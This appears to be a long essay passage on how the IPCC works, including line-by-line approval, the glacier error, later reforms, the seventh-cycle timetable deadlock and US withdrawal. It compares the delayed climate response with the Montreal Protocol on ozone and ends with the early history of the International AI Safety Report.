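The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on members of the public in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people read them as closer to 50% than the official ranges. For example, they took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this gap.

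### What government approval buys and what it costs

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the science, because its own delegates agreed to every sentence. It also makes officials in many countries read the findings closely. Climate negotiators can then argue about what to do without first agreeing on whether the planet is warming.

Government approval gives a report limited protection. At the UN climate summit in December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and were willing only to "note" it. But they did not reopen the findings, which suggests that approval had worked in part.

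The drawback of requiring government approval was clearest in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve Working Group III's summary for the Fifth Assessment. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several developing countries objected. Under the 1992 climate convention, developing countries had no duty to cut emissions, and negotiators were working on what became the Paris Agreement of 2015. Grouping countries by income could have been used to argue for changing which countries had to make cuts. Because the summary needed consensus, the figures and the accompanying text were removed.

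Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described a similar loss in an open letter to the IPCC's leaders that month. Governments had removed almost three-quarters of the text on his subject because each objected to whatever might hurt its negotiating position. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. He thought the delegates were doing their jobs, but that the procedure gave them a conflict of interest because many of them also negotiated climate treaties.

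The objecting governments had a reasonable point too. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had all worked on the report, argued in *Science* that no way of presenting such data is politically neutral. Grouping countries by current income draws attention to China's recent growth, while a chart of emissions since 1850 would draw attention to Europe and the United States. The IPCC could have shown several groupings side by side. Removing them all protected every government from an awkward chart but left policymakers with less information.

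The deleted figures remained in the full report and its Technical Summary, which governments do not edit line by line. Approval did not suppress the evidence or put false statements into the summary. But most ministers will never open the longer documents, and they cannot tell from the summary what was removed from the draft.

### The glacier error and the reforms of 2010–11

Governments had no part in the IPCC's most famous mistake. Working Group II's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the same rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which took it from a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's views. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not properly address their concerns.

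When the Indian government published a paper in 2009 that disputed rapid melting of Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the 2035 claim was poorly substantiated and that it had not applied its own standards of evidence. The claim filled only a few lines of a very long report and did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers. Even so, the slow and defensive response did great damage, since hundreds of millions of people depend on rivers that rise in the Himalayas.

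In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Its committee, under the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August. It found the assessment process successful overall but recommended changes to almost every part of it:

- Review Editors should make sure that authors respond to serious criticism.
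- Authors should mark and evaluate sources that no journal has peer-reviewed.
- Authors should give a probability only when they have enough evidence. The 2007 summary on climate impacts had attached high confidence to some statements too vague to test.
- The IPCC needed a conflict-of-interest policy, a faster way to correct errors, and an executive committee that could act between plenary sessions.

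Governments adopted most of the InterAcademy Council's recommendations by the end of 2011. The rules now include a procedure for using literature and a protocol for handling possible errors, and an Executive Committee oversees corrections. The council had recommended that the committee include three independent members, some of them from outside climate science. Instead, the IPCC fills it with its own chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs, and only staff have advisory seats.

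The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy requires its leaders, authors, Review Editors and technical staff to disclose professional, financial or other interests that could significantly impair their objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The policy distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest, so a scientist who publicly supports carbon taxes can still be an author. Experts from industry and campaign groups can also take part, because some of them know things that academics do not.

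An episode in 2011 showed why the IPCC needed such rules. Its press release for a report on renewable energy led with a scenario in which renewables met close to 80% of the world's energy needs by 2050. One of the report's lead authors worked for Greenpeace and had helped write the study behind the scenario. The finding was one of many in the report and may have been sound, but critics could fairly ask why an advocate had helped assess his own work. Disclosure makes such conflicts of interest easier to spot, but someone still has to act on them.

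The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does not cover the government delegates who approve the summary. A coal expert would have to disclose shares in a mining company, but a delegate from a country that depends on oil exports can argue over the text on mitigation without declaring anything. This is unavoidable if governments are to accept the result as their own, but the rules therefore don't address the conflict of interest that worried Stavins.

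### Is the IPCC too cautious?

In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with what had happened since and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes. Critics often accuse the IPCC of the opposite tendency, exaggeration.

Satellites showed sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2 millimetres. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than most models predicted. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because nobody could model it well. The report disclosed this omission, yet a reader who remembered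 only the range would have thought the danger smaller than many experts did.

Brysse and colleagues blamed the bias toward understatement on scientific culture more than on political pressure. Scientists value restraint, and a researcher who raises a false alarm usually suffers more than one who understates a risk. A large group that must agree on a text may also keep only the claims that everyone accepts. If they are right, taking governments out of the process would not remove the bias.

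Later evidence does not support a general tendency to understate. In a 2020 study, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did so after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual drivers of warming, such as emissions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, mainly because it overestimated how fast greenhouse gases would build up. The Himalayan error was also an overstatement. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined the 2007 report's regional findings and found no errors that undermined its main conclusions, but noted that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects.

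The charge therefore holds best for processes that scientists understood poorly, such as the collapse of ice sheets, and hardly at all for average temperature. That is still a serious weakness, because the most dangerous processes may be among those that nobody can model well. The IPCC has partly corrected it. In 2021 Working Group I added unlikely but very damaging outcomes as a topic, and warned in its summary that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high. The likely range for the same scenario ends at about one metre. Governments approved both figures, so line-by-line approval does not always keep alarming findings out of the summary.

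### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

In every cycle, governments have had to agree on when the working groups will publish. According to Carbon Brief, this took seven months in the first cycle and 23 months in the sixth. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and, more than three years later, has no timetable for its three main reports.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends at a UN summit in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). In October 2026 governments narrowed seven proposals to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th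 session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Ready before the November 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | The first two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | Only the first |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

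The options barely differ on the physical science. Governments are fighting over whether the stocktake will have a new IPCC report on mitigation, the report most likely to show that their own plans fall short.

Supporters of a slower timetable argue that researchers in developing countries need longer to publish work that the IPCC can assess, and that small ministries cannot review several long drafts at once. The lack of non-English sources and the small number of governments that commented in the last cycle suggest these problems are real. But the poorest countries, which would presumably suffer most from a rushed review, mostly want the faster timetable. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", although she considered some of the comments about inclusion legitimate.

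The October session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Governments also failed to agree on a budget, because some objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one schedule. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the meeting a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the talks. Without a 2027 budget, the secretariat could not have used its existing funds for author meetings and much of its daily work.

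Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections and power cuts would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said afterwards that fewer than ten had managed to. Governments will next consider the timetable in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so those who wanted a delay may already have got it, even though their option was never approved.

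Authors have kept drafting during the deadlock, and it has not changed any scientific finding. It has shown that the consensus rule gives a few governments power over when the findings are published, as well as how the summary is worded.

### The United States and the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international organisations and treaties. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) gives as his reason that belonging to them is contrary to US interests. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal points out that the IPCC is not a treaty and has no procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a later president could send a delegation again.

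In practice the US government had already stopped participating. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988, and it missed the next one in October. NASA ended its contract to support Working Group III, whose American co-chair, Kate Calvin, lost her job as the agency's chief scientist. The government nominated no authors for the Seventh Assessment and paid nothing into the IPCC's budget in 2025.

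The loss of money matters because the United States has supplied about $67 million, or about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct donor, the European Union. The IPCC has therefore run for almost four decades on only about $220 million in voluntary contributions, so other countries could replace the American share if they wanted to. They did so when the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017. By October 2025, however, the IPCC was warning that contributions from countries and other organisations were falling faster each year.

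American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at US institutions across the three working groups. Organisations other than the US government nominated them, and universities and charities have raised money for their travel, so the next reports can draw on American expertise. But if the US government stays away from the approval sessions, it will have no say over the summaries and will be freer to reject findings that its delegates never approved.

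## The delay between warning and action on climate, compared with ozone

The IPCC was founded in 1988, 92 years after a scientist first calculated how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, only 13 years after chemists first described the threat to it. Both problems come from invisible gases that mix through the whole atmosphere, so comparing them helps separate the scientific causes of delay from the political ones.

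### From Arrhenius to Paris

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He expected the doubling to take thousands of years and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. For decades few scientists worried, partly because most assumed the oceans would absorb the extra gas.

Settling the matter required reliable measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began taking them at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in March 1958, according to *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average for 1959 was 316 parts per million (ppm), and it rose every year after that in the record published by NOAA (2024).

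President Johnson's science advisers warned him in 1965 that carbon dioxide might noticeably change the climate by 2000. In 1979 a small group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the evidence for the US National Academy of Sciences. The group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, and saw no reason to expect the effects to be negligible. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C.

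Diplomacy began in earnest after 1988, and three agreements followed:

- The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) committed countries to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Rich countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this was not binding.
- The Kyoto Protocol (1997) set binding limits for industrialised countries, on average about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–12. It took effect in 2005, without the United States.
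- The Paris Agreement (2015) aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Every country must set itself a target and report on its progress, but no country has a legal duty to meet its target.

| | 1990 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 354 ppm | 426 ppm | 428 ppm |
| Yearly emissions from fossil fuels and cement | About 23 billion tonnes | 38.4 billion tonnes | 38.2 billion tonnes |

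Fossil CO2 emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1990, based on the 2025 figure in Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). The air held around 278 ppm of CO2 in 1750, and nearly half of the increase since then has come after the IPCC's first report in 1990. The 1990 concentration comes from Keeling's Mauna Loa series and the later ones are world averages from *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), but using two sources makes little difference to the comparison.

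The small fall in fossil-fuel CO2 emissions projected for 2026 is probably not the start of a lasting decline. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, says in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall largely to the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which cut oil use. A rise of up to 0.6% is still possible, and peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia will push total CO2 emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

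### Where the time went

| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to expert agreement | Arrhenius, 1896 | Charney report, 1979 | 83 |
| Expert agreement to treaty | 1979 | Framework convention, 1992 | 13 |
| Treaty to binding targets | 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 5 |
| Binding targets to falling world emissions | 1997 | Not yet | 29 so far |

The first stage was the longest, but little of it counts as delay. Until Keeling's measurements, nobody knew that carbon dioxide was building up, and from 1958 experts needed only 21 years to reach broad agreement. Some of the other dates are also debatable. Counting Kyoto from the year it took effect would put 13 years between the treaty and binding targets, and 21 years after them.

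On either count, governments lost the most time after they had accepted the science, signed a treaty and agreed on targets. Annual emissions were also much larger by then, so each year of delay did more harm than a year of delay in the 1960s.

The last stage has brought some progress. Dozens of countries have cut their emissions. Carbon Brief reports that total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year in 2016–25, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. A British think tank's figures, cited in Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025), put the warming expected by 2100 at 4°C before the Paris Agreement and 2.6°C now. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for part of that progress, and it is hard to tell how much of it the agreement caused.

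### Was the science too uncertain?

Scientific uncertainty is a good explanation for inaction before 1979 and a fair one for some years after. The IPCC wrote in its first report, in 1990, that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the human effect on temperature beyond doubt, so a minister who hesitated then was not being unreasonable.

Scientific uncertainty is a poor explanation for the later delay in acting on climate. The 1979 Charney report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013. Governments signed the 1992 climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol even though this range had not narrowed. Emissions kept rising even as governments became far more certain that humans were causing the warming.

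President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. He objected mainly to the cost for Americans and the lack of limits on China and India, but he also said the science was incomplete. His administration then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review it. In June the academy broadly agreed with the IPCC, but Bush still did not accept the treaty.

### Free riding

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 similar countries could make a cut that costs it 10 and brings every country a benefit of 1. If all of them make the cut, each pays 10 and receives 100. But each country's own cut brings it only 1 of that benefit, so it is 9 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. The two AI developers deciding whether to pause faced the same problem, with far fewer participants.

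Scott Barrett, an economist who has studied environmental treaties for decades, argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that free riding is the main reason they fail. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut emissions by 20% by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the Toronto target for themselves, and none met it. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on the condition that the other rich countries adopt one too, and before Kyoto it offered a 15% cut on similar terms. The others refused both times, so Europe dropped the tax and settled for a cut of 8%.

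A climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require deep cuts, and Barrett argues that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. Russia accepted a limit equal to its 1990 emissions after its economic collapse had already taken it far below that level, so it had a surplus to sell. *Why Cooperate?*, which discusses Barrett's book on global public goods, adds that only 38 countries had limits and more than 150 had none.

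Kyoto's main penalty was also easy to escape. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one or refuse to take part. Canada left the protocol before any penalty could apply.

Barrett contrasts this with trade law, under which the injured party punishes the violator. When the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union won the right to retaliate and prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Climate treaties are harder to enforce in this way because the harm from one country's emissions falls on everybody, so no single country has enough reason to bear the cost of punishing it.

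Barrett (2000) himself noted that researchers disagree about how much free riding matters in making treaties. In 2020 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that governments pass or reject climate laws mostly because of fights between domestic groups that stand to gain or lose, and pay less attention to what other countries do than free-riding theory predicts. The European Union, for example, went ahead with Kyoto after the United States had rejected it.

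Free riding also only partly explains recent emissions data. The Global Carbon Project reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause, and that half of those avoided emissions are in China. No treaty would have punished China for building less. Free riding explains well why climate treaties are weak, but a country has little reason to leave the work to others once clean energy is cheaper.

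### Unequal costs

Climate negotiators also had to divide the cost among countries with very different wealth and responsibility for past emissions. Developing countries argued that they had not caused the build-up of carbon dioxide and should not have to give up growth to fix it. Rich countries replied that they could not stabilise the climate on their own. Both were right, and the Kyoto Protocol dealt with the disagreement by setting no emission limits for developing countries.

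The Kyoto Protocol bound rich countries but not developing ones, which made it unacceptable in Washington. In July 1997, five months before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement. Many senators feared that factories would move abroad and take their emissions with them, so Americans would lose jobs without much benefit to the climate.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2011) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected the climate treaty because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. Daniel Magraw objects in the same publication that Sunstein understates the differences between the two problems, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable here. Magraw's criticism is fair as to what the United States should have done, but Sunstein still seems right about why its government acted as it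 did, since expected costs were central to both the Senate's and Bush's objections.

Costs also differ within countries. A coal miner or an oil company can lose a great deal from a policy that helps most people slightly, so they have more reason to organise than the people who benefit.

### Organised opposition and Exxon's own projections

Oil companies understood the problem early. In 2015, journalists discovered that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how good the company's science had been.

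The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections of future temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had produced 12 of these with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest, and counted it as accurate if it matched the observed trend within statistical uncertainty.

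Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Twelve passed once the researchers adjusted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. Without that adjustment, but with each graph or table counted only once however many scenarios it contains, ten of 12 passed, or 83%. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, much the same as academic and government models of the time.

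A projection with wide error bars can pass such a test too easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

ExxonMobil's scientists had expected the human effect on temperature to become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. But in 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote publicly that there was not yet enough scientific understanding "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still publicly stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013. ExxonMobil has said that its critics' accusations are false. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science'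 puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of that defence.

Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. They disclose in the paper that both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in those companies. But the documents are public and the method is standard, so anyone who doubts the numbers can check them.

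The study convincingly shows that ExxonMobil contradicted its own science, but it doesn't measure how much delay this caused. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and independent scientists had equally good models, so governments did not lack the information. ExxonMobil contributed to the delay by making a well-supported conclusion look doubtful. This probably mattered most in the United States, where climate treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The country's absence then weakened the Kyoto Protocol for everyone. The doubt ExxonMobil spread cannot explain why emissions grew so quickly in China and India.

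### What the IPCC's reports changed

| IPCC report | What was new | What negotiators did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A first assessment that governments had accepted together | Opened treaty talks that December and agreed the convention in 1992 |
| 1995 | Evidence of a "discernible human influence" on climate | Agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 |
| 2001 | Humans had likely caused most recent warming | Finished Kyoto's rules without the United States |
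| 2007 | Very likely | Failed to agree a binding successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in 2009 |
| 2013–14 | Extremely likely, and a limit on total emissions for any given level of warming | Agreed the Paris goals in 2015 |
| 2018, on 1.5°C | Emissions must reach net zero by about 2050 to stop at 1.5°C | Many governments adopted net-zero targets |
| 2021–23 | Human influence is "unequivocal" | Called in 2023 for a transition away from fossil fuels |

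The order of events does not prove that the reports caused the agreements. Governments decided in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol, months before the IPCC finished its second assessment. The evidence of influence is strongest for the 1990 and 2018 reports. The UN launched negotiations within months of the 1990 report. Few countries had net-zero targets before the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, and many that adopted them took both the idea and the target date from it.

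The reports mainly changed countries' stated goals. Small island states, for instance, could use the 2018 report to show what an extra half a degree of warming would do to them. But a report cannot make it cheaper for a country to cut its emissions or costlier to stay outside a treaty, and the IPCC is not allowed to recommend who should pay. Barrett's criticism of the Toronto target, that no one in particular is responsible for meeting a target shared by everyone, also applies to many of the later goals.

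The Paris Agreement was meant to improve on earlier climate pacts by regularly reviewing each country's efforts. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett tested the agreement's design in an experimental game and concluded that, like the earlier pacts, it gives countries too little assurance about one another's efforts.

### Ozone, from hypothesis to treaty

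In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, threatened the ozone layer. The gases are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light and skin cancer.

The US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans two years later. But other uses kept growing, and the manufacturers disputed the science and lobbied against further limits, much as oil companies later did over climate.

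In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required "appropriate measures" but no specific cuts. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this hole. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the century.

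Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements that same month, and an international panel confirmed the link only in March 1988. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, then announced that it would stop making them.

The original treaty's 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Barrett counts seven adjustments and amendments by 1998. In 2007 governments sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs but also damage ozone. In 2016 they extended the treaty to HFCs, which are harmless to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases.

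Using the same stages as for climate, the ozone response took two years to go from discovery to expert agreement, nine more to reach a treaty and two more to set binding targets. World production of CFCs began to fall about two years later. The whole process took some 15 years, compared with 130 so far for carbon dioxide, or 68 if the climate count starts with Keeling.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. At its worst in 2025, the Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). Weather could explain one mild year, but WMO head Celeste Saulo said the layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades, as Wang (2026) reported in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*.

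### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Montreal Protocol limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30, its consumption is 80 tonnes. A member therefore cannot meet its limits by closing its own factories and importing the same chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol also bans trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would lose its suppliers and customers. Barrett writes that this threat was enough, so members never had to use the ban against countries that stayed out. The threat was believable because members would have gained by carrying it out, as the ban protected their industries from outside competitors. The treaty also allowed for a ban on goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as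 some electronics, but experts judged that unworkable and governments dropped it. A climate treaty would face this difficulty with almost every product, because the emissions from making two identical steel bars can be very different.

Threats alone would have been unfair to poorer countries, which had used few CFCs and now wanted refrigerators. The protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply. From 1990 a Multilateral Fund also paid their "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of using substitutes. Rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Barrett's pamphlet for the think tank Policy Exchange, *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). China and India, which had stayed out of the original agreement, joined in 1991 and 1992, after governments created the fund.

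Kyoto's scheme for paying developing countries worked less well. It gave credits for individual projects, many of which destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. Barrett cites an estimate that governments could have eliminated the gas directly for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. Some manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling their refrigerants.

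The protocol's assessment panels have kept it up to date. One covers the science of the ozone layer and published its latest *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* in 2026, and another covers effects on health and the environment. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, has no real equivalent in the climate system. Its members come from the industries concerned, the bodies that set their technical standards, and the agencies that regulate them. For each use of an ozone-depleting chemical, they work out whether a substitute exists and how soon a company could adopt it. Before the 2007 decision on HCFCs, for instance, they analysed refrigeration, foams, medical sprays and fire protection separately.

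Governments then use this advice to set deadlines. Companies know that a new substitute will lead to a phase-out of the chemical it replaces, so a firm that invents one can expect the treaty to create a market for it. Governments can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. The IPCC's plenary, by contrast, needs consensus even to set its timetable.

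A panel full of industry experts has a conflict of interest, since a member whose employer does not sell a substitute may say that none exists. The treaty's results suggest that governments managed this risk reasonably well, probably because a firm with a good substitute wanted an early deadline as much as its competitor wanted a late one.

Compliance has been very good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising again, although all production should have ended in 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could find the violation because they could measure the gas in the air, wherever it came from.

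### Which conditions mattered most

Ozone was an easier problem, as Barrett accepts. Losing the ozone layer would harm everyone, whereas gradual warming benefits some people. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the benefits of switching were large, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. The few companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. An oil company has no such advantage in making solar panels. Fossil fuels also powered nearly the whole economy, and a coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years.

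Cheap substitutes, and producers who could profit from them, were probably the most important conditions for reaching any deal. They explain why the CFC industry's opposition collapsed in a few years, while oil companies' opposition lasted for decades. The trade ban and the fund then did most to bring in the rest of the world, and neither would have worked as well alone. Poorer countries would have had good reason to call the ban unjust if they had received no funding, and some might have kept selling CFCs to anyone who wanted them if trade had stayed open.

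Scientific agreement was necessary, but it explains less of the difference in delay between ozone and climate than people often assume. Experts supported the CFC hypothesis in 1976, but governments needed another 11 years and the shock of the ozone hole to agree on cuts. The panels mattered most after 1987, when governments had accepted binding limits and needed to know how fast they could tighten them.

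The treaty itself also created some of the favourable conditions. In 1987 manufacturers lacked good substitutes for many uses of CFCs, and they invested heavily in finding them once they knew the CFC market would disappear. Barrett observes that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. By one estimate he cites, the Montreal Protocol has also cut greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto was meant to, because CFCs trap heat.

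## The International AI Safety Report

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, modelled on the IPCC, but the resulting organisation had a different role. Governments got a regular scientific assessment only after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. That assessment became the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have written two full editions.

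### Early proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced their plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. The mandate Trudeau published that December already differed from the IPCC's, because the panel was supposed to guide policies, which the IPCC may not recommend. The panel would "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" and write reports when its members asked for them, on subjects from data privacy to the future of work.

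The United States refused to take part because it thought the plan too restrictive, according to Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence*. The founders renamed the project the Global Partnership on AI. Science|Business reported that the first Trump administration dropped its opposition in May 2020, as it grew more worried about China shaping the technology. The Partnership started work the next month with 15 founding members, not including China. Its experts did research and pilot projects from hubs in Montréal and Paris, and Bengio co-chaired the group on responsible AI. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to form a partnership of 44 countries. Science|Business (2024) called this an unexpected result for a "hyper-ambitious" project.

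By then others had revived the original idea. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed one before they rushed into "over-regulating". They proposed a panel in which computer scientists, not diplomats, would tell governments which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. The panel would do no research of its own and propose no policies.

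Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out the design eight days later in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The panel would have no regulatory power, and it would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information. Two of the signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies that the panel would study, and a panel without power was convenient for both. But the signatories had also noticed a real problem, since companies hold much of the evidence. Their solution relied on trust and gave the panel no right to demand anything.

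The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report on the "State of the Science" of frontier AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it, according to the UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The report was a smaller commitment than a permanent panel. Bengio names the IPCC as its inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

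### Who writes the report and who has the last word

Under the rules in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio chooses the writers and makes the final decision on scope, content and wording. The writers review existing research and may not recommend policies. Because AI develops quickly, they may use high-quality sources that have not been peer-reviewed.

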